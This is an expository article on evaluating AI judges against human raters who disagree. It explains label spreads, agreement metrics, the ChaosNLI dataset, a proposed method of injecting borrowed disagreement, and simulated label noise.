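# Testing AI judges with disagreement borrowed from human raters

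## Human disagreement and the testing of AI judges

An AI judge is a model, usually a large language model, that rates or labels outputs in place of a human rater. Its operator gives it an output from another AI system, a set of instructions (for instance, to decide whether a comment is toxic) and a list of permitted answers, and the judge chooses one of those answers. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for such evaluations, lists text summarization, safety work and data labeling as representative uses. It attributes the popularity of AI judges to their strong performance, scale and low cost.

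A judge can replace human raters only if its ratings resemble theirs, so developers first check it against human ratings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the usual procedure. Several people rate each item in a validation set, and the developer combines their ratings into a pooled label, normally the majority, median or mean. The judge then rates the same items, and the developer reports how often it matches the pooled label.

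*SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether language models follow the norms of research integrity. Three people labeled a sample of 1,000 model responses, and their majority vote was the reference for testing AI judges. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, matched that vote on 90.8% of the 997 usable cases. Agreement was lowest on the style of prompt the benchmark calls "covert", both among the three people and between people and judges. A judge's weak score on these prompts may therefore be partly due to the prompts themselves.

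### What a pooled label leaves out

Suppose ten people decide whether comment A is toxic, and six say yes and four say no. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the item's label spread. The pooled label is the majority's answer, "toxic". Comment B gets the same pooled label, but from all ten people. A judge scored against the pooled label loses a point on each comment if it answers "not toxic", even though four of the ten people gave that answer for comment A and none did for comment B. Items on which raters split, like comment A, are contested items, while those on which all or nearly all raters agree, like comment B, are consensus items.

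Contested items can make up much of a benchmark. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes. Six people had scored each message from 0 to 4 for how well it described the change. All six gave the same score on only 8.5% of the messages, and the highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points on nearly half.

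Pooling raters' answers into a single label can also distort a model's score. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, simulated items, some of which had more than one correct answer. Scoring against a single label understated the model's true performance, and the gap grew with the share of such items. This result depends on the extra answers being correct, which the simulation could stipulate. With real ratings, whether the extra answers are correct depends on why the raters disagreed.

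### Four sources of disagreement

Researchers sort the causes of disagreement in several ways. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists five causes, drawn from 132 publications and ten interviews. Testing AI judges requires separating four sources of disagreement.

Rater error is a failure to follow the instructions. People interviewed by Harvey and colleagues blamed it on fatigue and shortcuts, such as judging a passage's sentiment by its keywords instead of reading it carefully.

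Ambiguity exists where the item or the instructions allow more than one reasonable reading. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of raters who must classify the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" as derogatory or not. An American may read "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of ambiguity caused by instructions. In the phrase "Berlin decided", a rater may mark Berlin as a place or as an organization unless the guidelines specify which.

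When criteria are vague, raters read the item the same way but have no clear standard for judging it. Two people may agree on what a long chatbot reply contains but disagree on whether its length makes it unhelpful.

Raters with settled differences of view still disagree even when the text and the criterion are clear to everyone. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background does, and that political and racial attitudes correlate with toxicity ratings. They also report that demographic traits do not consistently explain differences on less charged tasks, such as rating word similarity.

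In practice, these sources are hard to tell apart. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which raters must identify evaluative religious speech and come across the sentence "The pure misery in these men's eyes is heartbreaking. Bless them!" The category's boundary is vague, and a rater's background probably affects where they draw it.

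Comment A's six-to-four vote could have come about in several ways. The comment may be plainly toxic, and four raters made a mistake. Six people may have taken one word as an insult and four as a joke. All ten may have found the comment mildly rude, with six setting the bar for "toxic" below that level and four above it. Or six may believe that mocking a religion is toxic and four that it is fair comment, and each would answer the same way next month. Ten yes-or-no votes reduce to one number, which is the same in all four cases, so it can't show which process produced the votes.

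A rough calculation suggests that error alone could split ten raters 6–4 on about 37 of every 1,000 items that each have one right answer. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Suppose all of this inconsistency came from independent slips on yes-or-no questions. A rater who slips with probability e contradicts an earlier answer with probability 2e(1 − e), and setting this equal to 0.25 gives e ≈ 0.146. The chance that exactly four raters in ten slip is then 210 × 0.146⁴ × 0.854⁶, or about 0.037. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the inconsistency comes from people wavering on unclear items.

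A researcher needs more than the counts to tell the sources of disagreement apart. Harvey and colleagues recommend asking the same people to rate the same item again, because settled views should recur and random slips should not. They also suggest giving raters an option to mark items that cannot be labeled. Mistaking the source of disagreement can affect annotators' pay. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when the task itself was probably unclear.

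Another method is to ask the raters for their reasons. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic reasoning in online comments, reviewed their own disagreements. They had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected errors and set aside answers that differed without conflicting, the figure was at least 72% for every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreement to different but valid interpretations. They may have been too generous about their colleagues' interpretations, so the share they judged valid could be too high, but a good part of the apparent disagreement clearly came from errors or from answers that did not conflict.

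### Noise or information?

The older way to handle a split is to average the labels, on the assumption that each item has one true label and that errors cancel out. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) disputed that assumption, claiming that "disagreement is not noise but signal". Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two marked terms. For a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Another sentence reports that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" on this one, and the sentence is in fact unclear about how the two terms relate. Aroyo and Welty found that more detailed guidelines removed such splits but did not improve the labels, because they forced workers into choices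 the workers might not think valid. Even so, they did not keep every label, and they flagged workers who consistently disagreed with everyone else as low quality.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement between raters is only noise. Their task was natural language inference, in which raters judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fifty people rated each of 500 sentence pairs on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one true value, with a wider spread for harder pairs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to part of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten held-out ratings. Of the 496 pairs that passed quality checks, about 20% had a substantial second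 cluster.

Both camps can cite this result. The second clusters reappeared in ratings that were not used to fit the model, which is evidence against random noise. But a single hump described most pairs well, and a second cluster can also come from systematic error. If a third of raters misread the same word, their mistakes will cluster, and a new sample of raters will reproduce the cluster. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether missing context caused the disagreement. They expected more context to reduce the variance of the ratings, but it rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for full paragraphs. They call this test exploratory because longer texts also demand more attention from raters.

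Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the information camp the term "human label variation", which covers plausible differences between labels and excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank accepts that some questions have a single true answer, such as whether an image contains a bird, but denies that many questions about language do. The weak point of this position is that its definition requires separating errors from signal, which few datasets do. Plank concedes that work on this separation is "largely overlooked".

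The remaining dispute is mostly about how much of the disagreement among raters is noise. Kraus and Kroll say this depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is noise. Labeling sexist language draws on raters' own beliefs, so raters should disagree, though Kraus and Kroll argue that some of this disagreement is also noise.

### ChaosNLI

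Ten raters give only a rough estimate of how a population's labels are spread. If the population divides evenly on an item, about two in five panels of ten will split 6–4, half of them in each direction. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, therefore collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still uses the resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, to compare the probabilities that language models assign with the spread of human labels.

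ChaosNLI draws on three older collections, SNLI, MNLI and αNLI. Nie and colleagues took the whole development set of αNLI, but from SNLI and MNLI they took only items on which just three of the five original raters had chosen the majority label. Contested items are therefore far more common in the SNLI and MNLI parts than in ordinary data. ChaosNLI's own raters had to pass a test of easy items, and the researchers kept checking them with items that had a near-unanimous answer. The raters' accuracy on those checks levelled off at around 92%, so the screening did not remove all error.

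The larger panels' majority differed from the old label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one item, raters judged whether a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones implies that she is listening to music. Three of the original five raters said yes, but 93 of the new hundred chose "neutral". The screened raters missed about 8% of the easy checks, so a 93–7 split is close to consensus, and the original 3–2 split was largely an accident of a small panel. On other items, the larger panels were still divided. The hundred raters split 50–50 on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise "is falling to safety".

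### Measuring agreement and distance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement. For a judge, it is the share of items on which its label matches the pooled label. For a panel, it can be the share of rater pairs who gave the same label. Ten raters form 45 pairs. On comment A, 15 pairs agree on "toxic" and 6 on "not toxic", so agreement is 21 out of 45, or 47%.

Percentage agreement can overstate how reliable raters are when one label dominates. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing how often raters of the same item disagree with how often they would be expected to disagree if the labels in the set were paired at random. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two raters label ten comments and disagree on two, which is 80% agreement. If half of their 20 labels are "toxic", randomly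 paired labels would differ 53% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or about 0.62. If only 2 of the 20 labels are "toxic", expected disagreement falls to 19% and alpha to about −0.06. He et al. use an ordinal version for rating scales, which treats ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

Labels can have a high alpha and still be wrong. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project that aimed for high agreement when classifying television violence and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

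Entropy measures how divided an item's raters are. The formula is −Σ p log p, where p is each label's share of the ratings. With logarithms to base 2, comment A has an entropy of −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.97, just under the maximum of 1 for two labels. Comment B has an entropy of 0. Entropy doesn't depend on which label is ahead, so a 4–6 split has the same entropy as a 6–4 split.

Total variation distance does reflect that difference. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two spreads. For comments A and B, it is ½ × (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4.

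| Votes, toxic–not toxic | Pooled label | Agreeing pairs | Entropy | Total variation distance from 6–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | toxic | 100% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 9–1 | toxic | 80% | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| 6–4 | toxic | 47% | 0.97 | 0 |
| 5–5 | tie | 44% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4–6 | not toxic | 47% | 0.97 | 0.2 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure, compares each of two spreads with their average. Its square root is a distance that runs from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues used that distance to test whether a new panel would reproduce ChaosNLI's spreads. They gave 200 items from each part to 100 new people, and the old and new spreads were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart on average. This shows that the spreads are stable, but they would also be stable if a steady fraction of people misread an item in the same way.

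The same distances can compare the spread of human labels with the probabilities that a judge assigns to each label. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) warns that such probabilities have two interpretations. A 60–40 split may be the judge's estimate of how people would divide, or its doubt about whether its own answer is correct.

None of these measures shows why the raters disagreed. That matters for a proposed test of AI judges, which takes an item that people agree on, gives it the label spread of a contested item, and checks whether the judge detects ambiguity. A 6–4 spread keeps its entropy when a researcher moves it to another item, but the double meaning, vague criterion, clash of values or careless clicks that produced it do not move with it. It is therefore unclear whether disagreement taken from one item can stand in for ambiguity in another.

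## How borrowed disagreement is injected and what that can show

Injection replaces the labels of a consensus item with the spread of labels from a contested item, called the donor item. The experimenter then scores the AI judge against the new labels. No published study appears to have carried out the full procedure, so the support for it comes from studies of its parts. The closest work either alters a judge's scoring labels at random or bases artificial disagreement on that of real raters, but not both.

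### The procedure

The experimenter starts with items that several people have rated and the judge's stored outputs on them. An output can be a single answer or a probability for each permitted answer. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculated probabilities from the scores a model assigns to each possible next word. In *SimBench*, a benchmark of how well language models predict the spread of people's answers, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked models trained to follow instructions to state percentages instead. For those models, the stated percentages were more accurate than probabilities calculated from next-word scores.

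The procedure then has six steps:

1. Choose the consensus items. The experimenter sets a threshold, such as 95% of raters giving the same label.
2. Choose the donor items. These are contested items from the same task, with the same permitted answers.
3. Match each consensus item with a donor item that has the same majority label. A clear "yes" item gets its spread from a donor on which most raters also said "yes".
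4. Draw k labels at random from the donor's spread and substitute them for the consensus item's own labels. The natural choice for k is the number of labels the item had before.
5. Set the share of consensus items to treat, such as 20%, and pick them at random. The others keep their labels and serve as a comparison.
6. Rescore the judge's outputs against the altered labels and compare the result with the original score.

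Small panels make it hard to find true consensus items. If a population divides 60–40 on an item, a panel of three will be unanimous 28% of the time, and a panel of ten 0.6% of the time. Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original raters had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items they had picked for ChaosNLI because raters disagreed on them. Some of that 0.31 is probably rater error, but five matching labels don't guarantee consensus. For the easy items they used to screen raters, Nie and colleagues required 50 labels each, with more than 95% identical. Studies that sort real items face a separate problem, because choosing items and scoring agreement with the same ratings can cause a selection effect.

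Donor items need large panels too, because the experimenter copies the whole spread of labels. ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per item, is an obvious source. Its αNLI part, in which raters choose the more likely of two explanations for an event, suits injection best. Its items tended to be either nearly unanimous or deeply divided, so one dataset could supply both kinds. Even the matching step is unreliable with five-rater donors, because many 3–2 majorities flipped in ChaosNLI's larger panels.

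As an example of a clear case, Nie and colleagues told raters that if "a guitarist is playing in a band", it is definitely correct that "some people are performing". Suppose a hundred raters all agree with that, and the donor is ChaosNLI's parachute item, on which raters split 50–50. (An even split has no majority, so the matching step needs a rule for ties.) After the injection, the data show fifty people doubting whether a guitarist in a band is performing. The parachute sentence leaves open whether the person is safe, but the guitarist sentence has no comparable ambiguity.

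### The case for injection

Injection is useful mainly because it gives the experimenter control. The experimenter knows which items have altered labels and how much disagreement each one received, and can increase the amount in steps. When raters disagree naturally, nobody knows how much of the split comes from error and how much from ambiguity or other causes.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, used this kind of control to test a measure of agreement between people who draw boxes around objects in images and name the objects. Real datasets can't show whether such a measure is right, since nobody knows the true amount of agreement in them. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst therefore wrote a program that adds known amounts of artificial disagreement to existing annotations, and confirmed that their measure fell steadily as the amount grew. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses a similar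 design to test a method that separates signal from noise in ratings. In its simulation, groups of raters are divided on a preset share of the 500 items, so the experimenters know in advance which items are contested.

Borrowed spreads are also more realistic than the simplest alternative, flipping labels at random, because they can reproduce deep splits among raters. Suppose ten people rate each item, and a fifth of the items divide them evenly while the rest are unanimous. One label in ten is then a dissent. Flipping each label on a set of unanimous items with probability 0.1 produces the same overall rate of dissent, but only about 1.3% of the items end up with four or more dissenters.

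Evidence from image labeling suggests that human disagreement has structure that uniform noise lacks. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst compared pairs of annotators across three datasets. Large offsets between two annotators' boxes were more common than a bell curve predicts, and most offsets were vertical or horizontal rather than diagonal. The supplement to *KαLOS finds Consensus* lists nine earlier programs for generating noise, three of which swap object labels uniformly at random.

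This realism covers only the shape of the disagreement. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst concede that their program "lacks coupling to image content" and suggest adding maps of where an image is visually uncertain. Injection has the same gap because it assigns spreads to consensus items at random, whereas real label errors are often item-dependent noise, meaning they are more likely on some content than on other content.

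Injection is also cheap, because an experimenter can reuse ChaosNLI's spreads of labels without paying for new ratings. Collecting the dataset's 464,500 labels took about a month and, at up to five cents per label, cost up to about $23,000 in raters' pay.

### Three versions of the test

Label-only injection changes the labels used for scoring but nothing the judge sees. An experimenter can instead show the judge the borrowed spread, for instance by adding to the prompt that six of ten raters said "yes". A more ambitious version changes the item so that its meaning becomes unclear. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library, generates tests that edit the item and check that a judge's score holds steady when an edit preserves the meaning and moves when an edit changes it. Changing the prompt or the item can reveal something about a judge's behavior because the judge can react to the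 change.

In label-only injection, the judge has nothing new to react to. Let x be everything the judge sees, f(x) its output, y the original labels, y′ the injected labels and m the metric. The change in score is

m(f(x), y′) − m(f(x), y).

The output f(x) is the same in both terms, so any change in score comes from the new labels and the way the metric compares them with that output. A change in either direction doesn't show whether the judge noticed ambiguity or struggled with it. A second run could produce slightly different outputs by chance, so the experimenter should store the outputs of one run and score those twice.

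Chen and colleagues ran a test of this type, using random changes instead of borrowed spreads. They had trained language models to match the spread of human labels. To check how robust the result was, they added changes of increasing size to the human spreads in the test set and rescored the models. They scored the models by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the probability the judge gave it. It is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly when a judge gives very little probability to a label that many people chose.

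On SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, the divergence of Chen and colleagues' fully trained judge rose from 0.525 to 0.612 when the labels were changed most. The divergence of a comparison judge trained only on majority labels rose from 0.743 to 0.836. Chen and colleagues treat the first judge's lower numbers as evidence that their training makes a judge more robust. But divergence rose by almost the same amount for both judges (0.087 and 0.093), so the fully trained judge stayed ahead mainly because it started ahead. On SNLI, the comparison judge's divergence fell slightly, from 0.715 to 0.709, which means the same judge matched the corrupted labels a little better than the real ones.

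### Two judges and one clear item

Suppose every rater answers "yes" on an item. Judge A gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, and judge B gives it 0.60. The item is clear, so A is the better judge of it. The experimenter then injects a 60–40 spread.

| Measure | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0 |
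| Expected agreement with one random label (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Likeliest answer matches the majority | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With two permitted answers, total variation distance is the absolute difference between the judge's probability of "yes" and the share of raters who said "yes". When that share drops from 1 to 0.6, judge A's distance rises from |0.95 − 1| = 0.05 to |0.95 − 0.6| = 0.35, while judge B's falls from 0.40 to 0. B now scores perfectly and A poorly, even though the item's own raters all said "yes". B's distance is zero whether its 0.60 is a forecast of people's answers or doubt about its own.

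Other judges also improve if the probability q they give "yes" is below 0.8. Below that value, a judge's distance from the injected labels, |q − 0.6|, is smaller than its distance from the original ones, 1 − q. A judge C that gives "yes" only 0.10 gets a clear item badly wrong, but its distance still falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the same improvement as B's. An experimenter who took a falling distance as a sign of sensitivity to ambiguity would credit C as much as B.

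Expected agreement gives a different ranking. It is the chance that an answer drawn from the judge's probabilities matches the label of one randomly chosen rater. After the injection it is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59 for A and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 for B, so A stays ahead. The general formula is 0.4 + 0.2q, so the judge that is more confident in the majority answer always scores higher. The gap between A and B shrinks by a factor of five, from 0.35 to 0.07, so telling them apart would take at least 25 times as many items.

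Expected agreement is no better as a test for ambiguity. If the item had really divided people 60–40, A would still score higher than B on it, even though B had predicted the split exactly. B would score better on total variation distance whether the split was real or transplanted. Neither measure can distinguish a contested item from a clear item with borrowed labels, because its inputs are the same in both cases.

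### Drawing a few labels from a spread

In the example, the injected labels reproduced the donor's 60–40 spread exactly. But most datasets have only a few labels per item, and three labels can't divide 60–40. If the experimenter draws three labels from that spread, a clear "yes" item has four possible results, from no "yes" labels to three.

| Labels drawn | Probability | Effect on the item |
|---|---|---|
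| 3 yes | 21.6% | No visible change |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 43.2% | A split with the original majority |
| 1 yes, 2 no | 28.8% | A split with the majority reversed |
| 3 no | 6.4% | A unanimous wrong label |

The majority reverses 35.2% of the time (28.8% + 6.4%), and the labels are unanimous 28% of the time (21.6% + 6.4%). Fewer than half of the treated items show the visible disagreement around the right answer that the experimenter intended. Most of the others end up with a wrong label or are left unchanged.

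Wrong labels are easy to mistake for a judge's failure on ambiguous items. If a judge answers every item correctly and the experimenter replaces the labels on 20% of the items with three-label draws, the judge's accuracy against the majority label falls to about 93%. The majority label is wrong on 35.2% of the treated items, and 0.20 × 0.352 is roughly 0.07. A report might describe this as a seven-point loss under ambiguity, even though the judge gave the right answer every time and the experimenter changed the answer key. The draws also distort distances. Judge B's 0.60 matches the donor's spread exactly, yet its average total variation distance from the three-label draws is 0.23, compared with 0.37 for judge A.

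Larger panels quickly make unanimous draws rare, but they reduce majority reversals more slowly. With a 60–40 split, nine labels are unanimous only 1% of the time but still reverse the majority 27% of the time. The reversal rate falls to 15% with 25 labels and to 2% with about a hundred.

The experimenter could redraw whenever a draw reverses the majority. With three labels, the surviving draws are 78% "yes" on average, so the injected disagreement is much milder than the donor's 60–40 split. If the experimenter also requires at least one dissenting label, every treated item ends up 2–1, whichever donor it came from. The donor's spread then has no effect on the result, and the experimenter can no longer claim that the disagreement is realistic. Copying the donor's shares directly preserves both the majority and the spread. This suits metrics that compare spreads, but it gives the treated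 items a spread that no panel of three could produce.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst ran into a related problem. Their program adds less noise than they specify, because some kinds of error use up boxes that other kinds would have altered, so they measured the shortfall. An experimenter who injects labels can similarly report how many treated items fell into each of the four groups, and repeat the draw many times to show how much the score varies.

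### Testing metrics and rankings

Label-only injection can show how a metric responds to disagreement, because only the labels change. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst used artificial disagreement this way to test their agreement measure. They checked that it fell as noise increased, and they also divided simulated raters into two camps with different labeling habits. Measured agreement was highest when the camps were split five to one and noticeably lower when they were split three to three. An agreement measure should behave this way, and one that doesn't would need fixing before anyone used it on real ratings.

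Injection can also test whether a ranking of judges depends on how many items are contested. The experimenter keeps the judges' outputs fixed, raises the share of treated items from zero to 100%, and notes where the order changes. Suppose judges A and B rate a set of clear "yes" items with the same probabilities as before, and a share s of the items receives an exact 60–40 spread. A's average total variation distance is 0.05 + 0.30s, and B's is 0.40 − 0.40s, so the two are equal at s = 0.5. A developer who expects one item in ten to be contested can safely prefer A, whose average distance would be 0.08 against B's 0.36. If more than half of the items might be contested, the ranking could reverse.

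Chen and colleagues' results are more useful as a ranking test than as a test of robustness. Their fully trained judge had lower divergence than the comparison judge on all four datasets and at every level of random change. Borrowed spreads would make this a harder test, because they can move a clear item much further than a small random change.

Injection can show that a ranking of judges is fragile, but a ranking that survives it can still change when the ratings are collected differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a retitled version of their paper on judges without gold labels, compared eight judges on a toxicity task. When each rater had to pick one answer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh. When the judges were compared against every answer a rater found reasonable, Mistral Small ranked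 first. Injecting ordinary label spreads probably wouldn't reveal this change, because a single answer doesn't record what else the rater would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no calculation can recover the missing information unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right.

### A negative control for hedging

A negative control is a test condition in which the effect under study cannot occur. If the effect appears anyway, the method is producing it. He and colleagues used one to examine GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage over people in judging contested code summaries. They put a human rater in GPT-4-turbo's place, and the human showed the same apparent advantage in judging the summaries' content. The advantage was therefore not evidence that the AI judged better than people.

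Transplanted spreads offer a negative control for claims that a judge tracks ambiguity. The experimenter assigns the spreads at random among consensus items with the same majority label, so a judge can't predict from an item's text how divided its new labels will be. If a metric still produces a high "ambiguity tracking" score, it must be responding to something else, most likely general hedging, which means giving cautious probabilities on every item.

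Distance measures are prone to this fault. *AmbER²* (2026), a paper on recognizing emotion in speech and text, points out that two "fuzzy" distributions are inherently closer together than two sharp ones. If a judge ignores the item and picks its probability of "yes" at random between 0 and 1, its average total variation distance is 0.50 from a unanimous label but 0.26 from a 60–40 split, so injection nearly halves the error of a judge with no skill.

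Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found the same fault in trained models. Kohli trained small language models on ChaosNLI. One version learned from the majority label alone and another from the full spread of 100 labels. Others learned from majority labels with the same amount of doubt added to every item, which is called label smoothing. With moderate smoothing, the target for every item was about 87% for the majority label and 7% for each of the other two.

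| Training labels | KL divergence from human spread (lower is better) | Entropy correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Majority label, moderate smoothing | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Full human spread | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Entropy correlation measures whether the model is more uncertain on the items that people disagree about more. Smoothing didn't improve it, because a model can't learn which items are ambiguous from targets that are equally uncertain for all of them. But smoothing improved KL divergence more than half as much as training on the full spread did. A researcher who looked only at KL divergence would have concluded that the smoothed model had learned a lot about human disagreement.

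Looking only at contested items would have been more misleading. Kohli split the test items into three groups by how much people disagreed. On the most contested third, heavy smoothing reached a KL divergence of 0.143, beating the model trained on the human spreads, at 0.167. On the clearest third it came last, at 0.265 against 0.121. The study used small classifiers and real labels, so it doesn't show how AI judges behave, but it does show that a model can score well by hedging on the items where researchers look for sensitivity to ambiguity.

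A baseline can remove part of the problem. Hu and colleagues score a model by 100 × (1 − d/d₀), where d is the total variation distance between its prediction and people's answers, and d₀ is the average distance for an even guess, which gives every option the same probability. Ten of the 45 models they tested scored below zero, meaning they did worse than the even guess. But this baseline detects only a judge that hedges evenly. Suppose we give a 60–40 spread to half of a set of clear "yes" items. The even guess is 0.3 away from the labels on average and scores 0. Judge B, which answers 60–40 every time, is 0.2 away and scores 33, the same as Judge A.

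Artificial judges known to lack skill are therefore useful controls. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test for AI judges, includes two in its simulations, one that assigns labels at random and one that always gives the most frequent label. Controlling for hedging requires a third, which gives the same cautious probabilities to every item with the same majority label. If this judge gets a good tracking score on transplanted spreads, the metric is flawed.

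Entropy correlation should pass the control, since random assignment makes its expected value zero. It can still fail if the experimenter pools items with different majority labels. Suppose donors with a "yes" majority are more divided than donors with a "no" majority, and the judge is less certain when it answers "yes". The correlation will then be positive even though the judge's uncertainty is unrelated to the disagreement among items with the same majority label. Calculating the correlation separately for each majority label avoids this.

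The transplanted spreads should also resemble the real ones in every other respect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on testing claims about how models explain their own answers, describes a similar control and its weakness. The researchers shuffled the answer labels in their training data and repeated the whole analysis, so that any remaining effect had to come from the procedure. The shuffled data contained many more distinct pairs of answers than the real data, and their design could not remove this difference. An experimenter can avoid a similar mismatch by giving the consensus items the same collection of spreads as the real test set, including the unanimous ones.

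Panel size limits how well any judge can score on the real items. Kohli found that the entropy of three labels correlates at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The correlation rises to 0.74 for ten labels and 0.85 for twenty. On a dataset like ChaosNLI but with three labels per item, a judge that knew every true spread would therefore have an entropy correlation of about 0.44. A judge's score should be compared with the scores from many random transplants at the same panel size, rather than with a perfect correlation of 1.

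## Simulated raters and how well they imitate real ones

Injection is one of several ways to make artificial labels. Researchers use the others mainly to evaluate training methods and statistical tests. Their experiments show which features of human disagreement are easy to copy and which are often lost.

### Four ways to make artificial labels

Let x be an item, y* its true label, y the label a simulated rater gives, and K the number of permitted labels. This table lists the methods from least to most realistic.

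| Method | Probability that a rater gives label y |
|---|---|
| Uniform flips | 1 − δ if y = y*, and δ/(K − 1) for each wrong label |
| Class-dependent flips | T(y*, y), a fixed table of error rates with one row for each true label |
| Item-dependent flips | p(y given x and y*) |
| Resampling | The share of item x's own raters who gave y |

Under uniform flips, every item has the same chance δ of getting a wrong label, and every wrong label is equally likely. Under class-dependent flips, the errors can vary with the true label. In a toxicity task, for instance, simulated raters might miss 20% of toxic comments but flag only 5% of harmless ones. Two toxic comments still have the same chance of being missed, even if one is a death threat and the other a sly joke. Under item-dependent flips, that chance can differ between comments, so simulated raters can disagree about the joke and still agree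 that the threat is toxic.

All three kinds of flip start from a true label, which a contested item may not have. Resampling needs only the item's existing ratings.

The simpler methods are still common. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), a paper on detecting wrong labels, tests its method on five text-classification datasets with uniform, class-dependent and item-dependent label flips, at error rates of 20% and 40%.

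Item-dependent flips need a rule for deciding which items are hard. One common rule combines an item's features with randomly chosen vectors to set the probability of each wrong label. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) warns that because the vectors are random, the resulting mistakes may not resemble those of human experts. It bases its own flips on a model's predictions and uncertainty. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) uses the mistakes of language models and compares them with uniform flips at the same error rate. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that a pool of differently trained classifiers can also stand in for raters, though its own method corrupts the inputs.

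### Human errors on CIFAR-10

In 2021, most research on training with wrong labels used artificial errors. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, tested whether human mistakes resemble class-dependent flips, in which the chance of each wrong label depends only on the image's true class. They paid crowd workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "truck" and "deer", with three workers per image. Judged against CIFAR-10's official labels, about 18% of the individual labels and 9% of the majority labels were wrong. Workers confused trucks with automobiles much more often than most other pairs, a pattern that a table of flip rates for each pair of classes can reproduce.

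Such a table can't reproduce differences between images of the same class. Wei and colleagues sorted each class into five clusters of similar images and calculated how often workers gave each label in each cluster. They then generated artificial labels with the same overall table of errors. The human error rates differed between clusters, while the artificial ones were nearly the same in all of them. A statistical test of this difference gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶, which overstates the evidence because the test repeated the clustering ten times on the same human labels, but the difference is plain even without the test.

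The difference also affected training. A standard image classifier trained on one human label per image scored 4.5 to 6 points lower than one trained on artificial labels with the same table of errors. Wei and colleagues also built a harder set, using a wrong label for every image that at least one person had mislabeled, and there the gap was 9 points. They attribute the gap to people mislabeling misleading images, because a classifier memorizes those wrong labels more readily. But the gap depended on the method and the dataset. One training method designed for noisy labels did slightly better with human errors, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the standard classifier's gap was only 1.2 points.

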